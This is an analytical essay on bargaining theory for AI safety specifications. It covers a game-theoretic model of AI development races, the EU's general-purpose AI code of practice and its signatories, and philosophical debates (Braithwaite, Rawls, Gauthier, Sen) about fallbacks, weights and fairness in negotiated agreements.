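A developer that could join an agreement on safe AI can instead build AI without the agreed restrictions, which is its outside option. Dalrymple's 2024 *Safeguarded AI* thesis includes a simple model of this choice, in which two players each choose between using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees and pursuing unconstrained "mainstream" development.

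The guaranteed path is safer but slower. For *T* years it yields only a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn, and after that it catches up. Money earned later counts for less, at a discount rate of 5.33% a year, which was the US central bank's policy rate when Dalrymple wrote. If γ = 1/1.0533 is the value today of a pound earned next year, the share of unconstrained AI's value that the guaranteed path retains is

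$$\alpha = \gamma^T + \alpha_0 (1 - \gamma^T)$$

With *T* = 10 and α₀ = 16.9%, the share is about 66%, which is the figure in the thesis.

In the model, an accident has a payoff of 0, and winning the race with an aligned, unconstrained system has a payoff of 1. If both players choose the same path, each has a 50% chance of winning. A player on the guaranteed path has little chance of beating an unconstrained rival. Dalrymple assumes that a project on the guaranteed path would be multilateral, and that if both players take this path, the loser would get at least 99% of the winner's payoff.

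As a simplified example, suppose that unconstrained development has a 50% chance of ending in an accident, that a player who loses to an unconstrained rival keeps 10% of the value, and that the guaranteed path never causes accidents and never beats an unconstrained rival. The first player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival takes the guaranteed path | Rival is unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes the guaranteed path | α | 0.05 |
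| First player is unconstrained | 0.50 | 0.275 |

Only α varies, so its value determines which game the players are in. If α is below 0.275, the game is a "deadlock", in which both players prefer an unconstrained race to mutual restraint. Between 0.275 and 0.50, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Above 0.50, it is a stag hunt, in which each player does best to show restraint if the other does and to race if the other races.

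| Years until the guaranteed path catches up | Value retained until then | Overall value α | Game | Confidence in the rival needed to choose restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock | No level is enough |
| 20 | 5% | 39% | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt | 85% |
| 10 | 17% | 66% | Stag hunt | 58% |

The 30-year row is Dalrymple's estimate of how people saw the guaranteed path in 2024. The 13-year row is how they might see it after a successful research programme, and the 10-year row is what Dalrymple hoped would actually be true by then. The 20-year row is an intermediate case added here. The programme aimed to make the agreement more valuable without having to make the race less attractive. In the bottom row, a player who leaves while its rival stays gets 0.50 instead of 0.66, so leaving is no longer a credible threat.

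In the 13-year row, the two players may still race even though both know that mutual restraint would be better, because each needs to be 85% sure that its rival will show restraint before doing the same. Inspections that let each check what the other is doing could help more here than another year off the timetable, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma inspections alone wouldn't be enough.

The result is also very sensitive to the discount rate. At 1% a year, the pessimistic path in the top row would retain 75% of the value instead of 23%, which would turn the game from a deadlock into a stag hunt even without any improvement in technology. Dalrymple used the higher rate to reflect the impatience of large investors. A government that cares about the next generation might use a lower rate, and so be playing a different game from the companies it regulates.

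The type of game also depends on the players' beliefs about accidents. Dalrymple varied the chance of an accident under unconstrained development, using the 1% discount rate. When accidents are unlikely, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, and as the risk rises the game becomes a stag hunt. When an accident is nearly certain, the conflict disappears, because racing is worth almost nothing and even a small chance of winning safely is better.

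The model leaves out some of the hardest parts of a real agreement. It has only two players, so nobody can form a group that excludes the others. Because the loser of a safe race keeps 99% of the payoff, the players have almost nothing to bargain over once they choose restraint. The model can show when developers would want an agreement on guaranteed AI, but not what specification they would agree on.

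### The EU's code of practice

Governments can also make a party worse off if it refuses an agreement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example. It describes measures that AI companies can take to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, but it isn't a formal specification that a verifier could check. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

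Article 56 of the EU AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice. If the code could not be finished by 2 August, or the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models) found it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules itself but did not have to. Companies' legal obligations would start on 2 August either way, so without an adequate code they would have either the Commission's rules or no agreed way of showing compliance. Companies that expected strict rules from the Commission had a reason to help finish the code, while those that expected it to hesitate had less to fear from delay.

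No company's consent was needed to draft the code, so the drafting was not a bargain in Nash's sense. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the work, with more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions. The largest developers could still put pressure on the drafters, because a voluntary code is of little use if they ignore it. When the third draft came out, the law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the previous version.

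The experts' final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that about 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its executive Joel Kaplan said in July 2025, in a statement that Mondaq quotes, that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list either, though their absence doesn't show that they considered the code and rejected it.

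A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such a company must show compliance by other means and report its measures to the AI Office. It is also expected to explain why those measures are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can expect the Commission to concentrate on whether they follow the code, and the AI Office promised to treat their incomplete compliance during the first year as good faith. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had joined a forum for signatories, led by the AI Office, to discuss guidance and technical developments.

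The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers cover companies whether or not they have signed. But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit is too busy to make its extra requests, refusing to sign is less of a disadvantage than the Commission's warnings suggest.

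Signing hasn't protected companies from scrutiny. Euronews described the rules' first enforcement test in October (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), and Uuk reported in late November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, about safety incidents (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). This doesn't show that signing was worthless, because nobody can observe how the Commission would have treated them if they had refused to sign.

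The list of signatures supports only modest conclusions about bargaining power. Meta apparently preferred to prove compliance in its own way rather than accept the final text, but its refusal doesn't show how strong that preference was or whether Meta would have accepted a softer text. xAI provides the clearest evidence, because it preferred the code for safety and another route for transparency and copyright. Its choice suggests that the value of refusing differs between chapters, and that a company's overall bargaining power is too crude a measure.

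The signatures of the other large developers are harder to interpret. These companies may have signed because refusing would have hurt them, or because the drafters had already given them what they wanted. Both explanations fit the list of signatories, but they imply opposite things about who had leverage. Comparing successive drafts would help, but a change that followed a company's objection might still have come from one of the other 1,600 submissions. The outside option principle makes interpretation harder still, because even a valuable alternative doesn't affect the text if the company already prefers the draft to it.

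The next revision of the code may provide better evidence. The AI Office has to review the code at least every two years, and signatories can withdraw at any time. By the next revision, companies will have seen whether Meta really faced more demands than signatories did. If it didn't, others will find it easier to threaten to leave, and the drafters will have more reason to take those threats seriously.

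## Whether bargaining writes existing power into the specification

The large AI companies had leverage over the EU's code of practice because they could refuse to sign it. Most of the other participants had nothing comparable to withhold. Critics of bargaining object that it rewards this kind of advantage, since a party gets better terms the less it would lose if the talks failed. In the two-party grid example, the residents get 0.40 if the fallback is the status quo and 0.61 if it is a random dictator. They do worse with the status quo as the fallback because the present grid serves them badly and the operator well.

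Verification makes the objection more serious. People often soften an unequal agreement when they carry it out. A repair crew might make an exception for a family with a sick child, or a court might refuse to enforce a clause. A controller proven to comply with its specification makes only the exceptions the specification allows. If the specification requires it to cut off remote areas first, it will do so in every shortage, and its certificate of compliance will still be valid.

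The advantage can also outlast the conditions that produced it. Suppose better equipment later adds 0.5 to what the operator can get at every level of the residents' payoff, and the parties renegotiate with their existing agreement as the fallback. Residents who start from 0.40 then get 0.62, while those who start from 0.61 get 0.78. About three quarters of the original gap remains after the renegotiation.

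### The trumpeter and the pianist

Philosophers have argued about this since they first applied game theory to ethics. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, proposed a way to arbitrate between two neighbours who both want to play music in the evenings and can hear each other. Luke plays classical piano, and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their payoffs, with Luke's first.

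| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| Luke is silent | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| Luke plays | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

Braithwaite assumed that without an agreement, both would play. Both playing is Luke's worst outcome, but Matthew slightly prefers it to silence, so Matthew has less to fear if they fail to agree. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

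This division came from Braithwaite's own rule, which compares the two men's gains on a common scale. Nash's rule favours Matthew far more. If Matthew plays on a share *p* of the evenings and Luke on the rest, Luke gains 1 − *p*/2 over the fallback and Matthew gains (1 + 7*p*)/9. The product of these gains is largest when *p* is 13/14, so out of 43 evenings Matthew would get 40 and Luke 3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give Matthew about 27. The choice of rule therefore matters a great deal here, although it made little difference in the grid example.

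So does the fallback. The following results all use Nash's rule.

| Fallback | Matthew's share of the evenings |
|---|---|
| Both play | 93% |
| Each man's lowest payoff | 86% |
| Neither plays | 69% |
| A fair draw for who decides | 50% |

Even with silence as the fallback, Luke gets fewer than half the evenings, because Matthew's playing bothers him less than his playing bothers Matthew. Only the draw divides the evenings equally.

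Rawls (1958) took up the example in a footnote to *Justice as Fairness*, supposing that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether anybody else is playing and Luke plays sonatas on the violin. Matthew now loses nothing when both play, so he has no reason to give up a single evening, and Braithwaite's analysis makes it fair for him to play whenever he likes. "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls wrote. Matthew has the advantage simply because he suffers less than Luke when they play at once, without having to threaten anybody as the parties do in Nash's threat game.

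Rawls did not object to game theory as mathematics, or as an account of how rational egoists might behave. He thought the mistake was to take the parties' preferences and positions as given and then expect a calculation to show what is fair. He kept this view. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) the phrase became "to each according to his threat advantage". In a later passage, quoted in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025), he requires a fair agreement to "eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time" within any society.

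In 1958, Rawls proposed instead that people agree on principles for judging complaints before they bring any. These principles will also bind them in later disputes whose details they can't foresee, so each person has a reason not to propose a principle that merely suits their present position. Rawls compared this to designing a practice in which one's enemy will assign one's place.

Stakeholders could choose a fallback this way, adopting one rule for every future specification. But some of them can predict which rule will favour them. A company that runs the grid, the water supply and the hospitals' computers can expect the status quo to favour it in nearly every dispute, so it will vote for the status quo as the fallback. Rawls's later theory dealt with this problem by imagining that people know nothing about their own position, but real negotiators can't set that knowledge aside.

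### Predicting a bargain and judging it

An economist can accept everything Rawls said and still use a bargaining solution to predict what people will agree to. Amartya Sen, writing about how households divide work and food between women and men, found it entirely plausible that the person with more to fear from a breakdown ends up with less. In many marriages, one person may accept worse terms because they would be even worse off alone, but Sen thought it odd to call the result just.

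A solver that writes a specification produces a bargain rather than predicting one, so its accuracy as a model of power is no reason to use it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly argues that a language model trained to win the approval of a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice". The paper treats people's preferences as evidence about what an AI system should do, and leaves the final standard to a further process that can distinguish legitimate disagreement from preventable harm.

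Sen also doubted that people's stated interests are a good guide to how well their lives go, because someone who has lived with deprivation for years may have stopped wanting much. This problem affects even the fallbacks that ignore what the parties now have. Suppose the residents are so used to blackouts that small improvements nearly satisfy them, and the utility they report is the square root of their true payoff, so that a true 0.25 counts as 0.5. Their true payoff then falls from 0.58 to 0.45 with the worst case as the fallback, and from 0.61 to 0.48 with a random dictator. Years of bad service have lowered their share, even though neither calculation includes the present grid.

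### What the numbers leave out

The economist John Roemer raised the more basic objection that bargaining theory describes outcomes only by the utilities they give the parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* illustrates the problem with an indivisible prize. In one case, either party would win a dollar. In another, the first party would win one dollar and the second would win ten. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both recommend a fair coin toss in both cases, because each party's scale runs from not winning to winning, which leaves out the size of the prize.

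This is a drawback of scale invariance, the property that lets a solver work without a common unit. A dispute in which residents need electricity for ventilators can have the same payoff table as one in which they want to heat swimming pools, and the solver must then give the same answer to both.

Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, agreed with Roemer's criticisms of bargaining theory as an approach to distributive justice, and with the conclusion that such a theory needs information about which goods people are dividing. Somebody still has to decide which goods matter, and Scanlon proposed looking for general interests that people share despite their different tastes, such as food, shelter, education and the freedom to practise a religion. Any such list can be disputed, but a person who thinks it unfair has to name the interest it neglects and argue for it,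 and a strong preference alone isn't much of an argument.

In a specification, this could mean protecting some goods before the bargaining starts. Suppose the parties accept that medical equipment in people's homes must have power, and that any specification that ensures this gives the residents at least 0.5. With the status quo as the fallback, the Nash solution then gives the residents 0.5 and the operator 0.75. The residents gain 0.10 from the requirement, and the operator still gets more than the 0.6 it would have without a deal.

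### Those who can refuse

The best argument for counting the parties' real alternatives is that some parties can walk away. If the operator refuses to install a fair specification, the residents are left with the old grid and a payoff of 0.1, so insisting on that specification may not help them. The philosopher Brian Barry called the resulting theory "justice as mutual advantage". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it leaves little room for redistribution, though its defenders can reply that an agreement cannot redistribute anything if nobody signs it.

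This argument justifies less than it seems to. The operator will accept any agreement that gives it more than 0.6, and the residents can get as much as 0.632 while leaving it that amount. Every agreement that gives the residents between 0.1 and 0.632 is therefore safe from refusal. Ordinary bargaining from the status quo gives them 0.40, but the operator's ability to refuse can't explain why they get that amount rather than another in the range. Bargaining from the random-dictator fallback gives the operator 0.631, which it also has no good reason to reject.

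If a rival developer's controller would give the operator 0.8, however, the residents can get at most 0.447 before the operator leaves, so the agreement at 0.608 is impossible. How fair an agreement can be therefore depends on how strong the parties' alternatives are, which a designer has to investigate case by case. Governments can also change those alternatives, as the EU does for companies that refuse to sign its code.

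Another defence is that a safety specification is the wrong place to correct inequality. If the operator is too rich, a government can tax it and let bargaining set the blackout limit. That works in a region with a functioning tax system, but it is less reassuring when the specification governs a very powerful AI system, because the parties who did well in the bargain might also control whether anyone can tax them later.

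Growth might also make unequal shares more tolerable. If everybody's resources doubled each year, a party with half as much as another would be only a year behind. But this helps only with things that grow. It doesn't help a patient who dies in a blackout, and if one party has twice as many votes on the specification as another, growth won't make their influence equal.

### Gains at other people's expense

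In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to keep bargaining as the basis of morality while correcting its starting point. He rejected the fallbacks that two economists had proposed. John Harsanyi used the threat point, and James Buchanan used whatever would happen if people never cooperated, which can include gains from robbery and coercion. Gauthier argued that, before anyone bargains, the fallback must exclude whatever a party has gained by making others worse off.

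Gauthier called this condition the "proviso", after John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others. According to *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990), it forbids a person from making others worse off than they could expect to be if that person were absent, except where this is necessary to avoid worsening the person's own situation.

Suppose part of the operator's profit comes from an old power station that pollutes the residents' air. Without the pollution, the fallback would be (0.2, 0.5) instead of (0.1, 0.6). Using this corrected fallback raises the residents' payoff in the Nash solution from 0.40 to 0.48 and lowers the operator's from 0.84 to 0.77. The correction removes an advantage that the operator should never have had, and doesn't require anyone to decide how much the residents deserve overall.

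The proviso forbids worsening somebody's situation, but not failing to improve it. This distinction gives awkward results in some cases. The stink bomb in the vendors' game is clearly forbidden, since nobody would ruin the first vendor's sales if the second vendor didn't exist. But if the operator didn't exist, the residents might have no grid at all, so an operator that threatens to stop repairs could say that it is merely withdrawing a benefit, unless it has already promised to provide one. The musicians' case is harder still, because each would play undisturbed every evening if the other lived elsewhere, and no timetable can give both of them that.

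An advantage can also survive the proviso because it harmed nobody. A rural district, for example, may have a poor fallback simply because it is remote. People also disagree about what the proviso implies for property, and much of anyone's fallback depends on property. Gauthier derived individual rights to person and property from the proviso, but *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that this derivation fails. It argues that Gauthier's own principles would give people broad freedom to use physical things but few rights to stop others from interfering.

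Gauthier argued that a strong party has reason to accept the proviso partly because cooperation without it tends to be unstable, since it rests on things like ideology, entrenched history or unequal technology. People who accepted bad terms under pressure will stop cooperating once the pressure lifts. A verified AI system could weaken this argument. If the controller keeps to the agreement whatever the residents later think of it, the operator has less to fear from their resentment and less reason to give up its head start.

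### What an equal lottery leaves unequal

Giving each party an equal chance of being dictator removes more existing advantages from the fallback than Gauthier's proviso does. Wealth, remoteness and the state of the present grid no longer affect it, whether or not they were acquired honestly. This is the only fallback in the table above that gives the two musicians equal time. davidad's clarified version loses most of this effect because it protects everybody's status-quo payoff.

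Even the unrestricted draw is equal only among those who take part, so it can't correct for leaving a party out. In the three-party grid dispute, the rural district expects 0.47 from a draw that includes it. If the organisers invite only the operator and the hospitals, the draw selects the loose or the strict limit with equal probability, and the district gets 0.2 from either. Conitzer and colleagues, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), ask which humans should provide input, as well as what to ask them and how to combine their answers.

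A party may also control what the others can get if they win the draw. Suppose the strictest limits require sensor data that only the operator holds, and the operator declines to share it. The residents' best outcome as dictator falls from 1 to 0.7, which would leave the operator 0.51. The fallback moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.35, 0.755), and the agreement moves from (0.61, 0.63) to (0.43, 0.82). The operator has recovered nearly everything it lost when the draw replaced the status quo by removing options that the solver would never have selected.

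Poverty can reduce a party's share even when the fallback is fair. Suppose a household with £1,000 and a company with £1 million are dividing £10,000, and each gets the same benefit from every doubling of its wealth. If they get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives the household about £3,430. If the fallback is a fair draw for the whole sum, the household gets about £3,560. The draw hardly helps because a poor household would much rather have a few thousand pounds for certain than an even chance of £10,000, while the company is nearly indifferent to the risk. Choosing the split that maximises the sum of the two parties' benefits would instead give the household all the money.

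Finally, someone has to build the model from which the solver calculates everyone's payoffs. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses "fair process" accounts of alignment, which ask people to agree on a decision procedure instead of on values, and describes such procedures as useful but incomplete. People who accept the procedure may still rely on imperfect measures of what they want, and may know too little to check the result. The residents might agree to an equal draw and never learn that the operator's engineers had recorded only outages that lasted more than an hour.

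Social choice theory can detect some failures of this sort. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys results showing when methods of combining human feedback provably violate reasonable conditions. But these conditions concern how a rule treats the judgements it receives, so they do not cover an outage that nobody recorded.

### Setting the weights openly

A designer who thinks a bargain favours the wrong party can adjust the parties' weights. The asymmetric Nash solution raises each party's gain to the power of its weight and maximises the product, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt did with moral theories. Here the designer chooses the weights, which again add up to 1. When two parties divide a fixed total, each gets its fallback plus a share of the surplus equal to its weight, such as two thirds of the surplus for a weight of two thirds.

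Economists usually choose the weights to describe bargaining power, for instance by giving the more patient party a larger weight, but a designer can choose them to counteract that power. The results for the two-party grid example, with the status quo as the fallback, are as follows.

| Residents' weight relative to the operator's | Residents | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 2 times | 0.47 | 0.78 |
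| 5 times | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 20 times | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The residents need about twenty times the operator's weight to reach the agreement that a random-dictator fallback produces with equal weights. That ratio is a fair measure of how much the choice of fallback affected the agreement. Giving the residents more weight can never push the operator below the 0.6 it would get without a deal. This is an advantage for a designer who worries about refusal, since the operator still has a reason to sign. A designer who thinks the 0.6 is itself ill-gotten has to change the fallback instead of the weights.

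The main advantage of explicit weights is that anyone can see and challenge them, whereas a fallback with the same effect can go unnoticed in an engineer's forecast. That doesn't settle what the weights should be. Weighting by population is simple, but it would let a city overwhelm a hospital. Weighting by need is better, though it reintroduces the comparisons between people that Nash's formula was meant to avoid.

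Someone also has to set the weights. If the parties bargain over them, they need a fallback for that negotiation too, and the party with the best alternative will win again. If the developer sets them, it alone makes a decision that the parties were supposed to share. An elected legislature or a randomly selected citizens' assembly seems better placed, particularly if it sets the weights for a whole class of specifications before anyone knows which disputes will arise, which is close to what Rawls had in mind. ARIA's 2024 call for proposals treated representative deliberation and the just distribution of AI's benefits as open problems separate from bargaining, so ARIA apparently didn't expect a formula to settle them.

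### Parties who cannot bargain

Some of those affected by a specification, most obviously animals and future people, can't refuse an agreement, make a threat or look for a better offer. A theory that bases justice on mutual advantage has trouble explaining why anyone should include them, because those who can bargain lose nothing by leaving them out. Rawls's 1958 account also has difficulty here, because it assumes that people are equal enough in power that none can normally dominate the rest.

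Writers on AI have mostly noted the problem without pursuing it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "society" in a sense that may include animals, the environment and future generations, and leaves the systematic study of their claims to future work.

A simple remedy is to appoint a trustee to bargain for people absent from the negotiation. Suppose a grid specification can either require full maintenance now or defer it for twenty years. The gains over the fallback in this example are invented.

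| | Operator | Residents today | Future residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain now | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Put it off | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If only the operator and today's residents bargain, the products are 4 for maintenance and 6.25 for deferral, so they put off the maintenance. Both gain, and the agreement is efficient for the two of them. If a trustee for future residents also bargains, the products become 16 for maintenance and about 3.1 for deferral, so the parties agree to maintain the grid.

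The trustee's influence comes entirely from the rules, though. Unlike the operator, which can take its money elsewhere, a trustee can block a deal only if somebody has given it a veto and enforces it. A trustee also needs to know what its clients would get without an agreement. For a farmed animal, the status quo is about as bad as a fallback can be, so bargaining from it would secure very little. For future people, the status quo may not be well defined, because a large decision about AI could change who is born. Someone who will exist only if the system goes ahead has no payoff in a world without it.

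Picking a dictator by lottery avoids that comparison, but the designer must decide how many tickets to give future people. If each of them had a ticket, living people would almost never win. If they all shared one ticket, each would count for almost nothing. The designer has to choose something in between, and only people alive at the time can object to the choice.

### Agreeing on norms instead

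In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for a contractualist approach. Instead of combining people's preferences, it aligns AI systems with standards that people with different values could accept under fair conditions. They think people will find it much easier to agree on norms than on how to rank all consequences or compare everybody's preferences. Adding up preferences also requires weights, and they expect even sharper conflict unless people let "a small set of actors" choose these for all of humanity.

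The Nash solution avoids part of this criticism because it doesn't compare one person's utility with another's. But it still weights their utilities, and the weights depend on the fallback, so whoever chooses the fallback indirectly chooses the weights. The small set of actors may be the people who prepare the forecast.

The contractualist approach fits Gabriel's earlier argument, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), that the central task for theorists is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection, even though they disagree about which moral principles are true. On that view, the residents and the operator don't need to share a theory of justice, but they do need to see the terms as fair and not just as the result of one side's greater power.

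This is difficult to carry out because the agreement is usually hypothetical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention "virtual bargaining", in which an AI system works out what people would have agreed to if they had negotiated. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) concedes that this is often impossible to determine in complex cases, and proposes that AI systems use less demanding approximations, as people seem to do when their decisions affect others. The paper measures the mutual benefit an agreement should produce by people's preferences or welfare, which leaves it open to Roemer's complaint that such measures omit what people are dividing.

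Hypothetical bargainers need a fallback, just as real ones do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contractarian theories include a "no agreement position", which theorists make more or less hostile depending on how they imagine life without rules of morality or justice. An AI system that simulates a negotiation between the residents and the operator has to assume what happens if the talks fail. If its designers choose the present grid as the fallback, the system will probably reproduce the present operator's advantage without the residents having taken part.

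Versions closer to Rawls avoid the fallback by removing the bargain. One person could reason through the choice alone, without knowing which party they will turn out to be. This suits broad norms better than precise limits. Behind such a veil, the residents and the operator might well agree that no district should go without power merely because it is remote. They would still have to decide whether a district may lose power for two hours or six, and at what price, and they may have no better way to settle that than bargaining.
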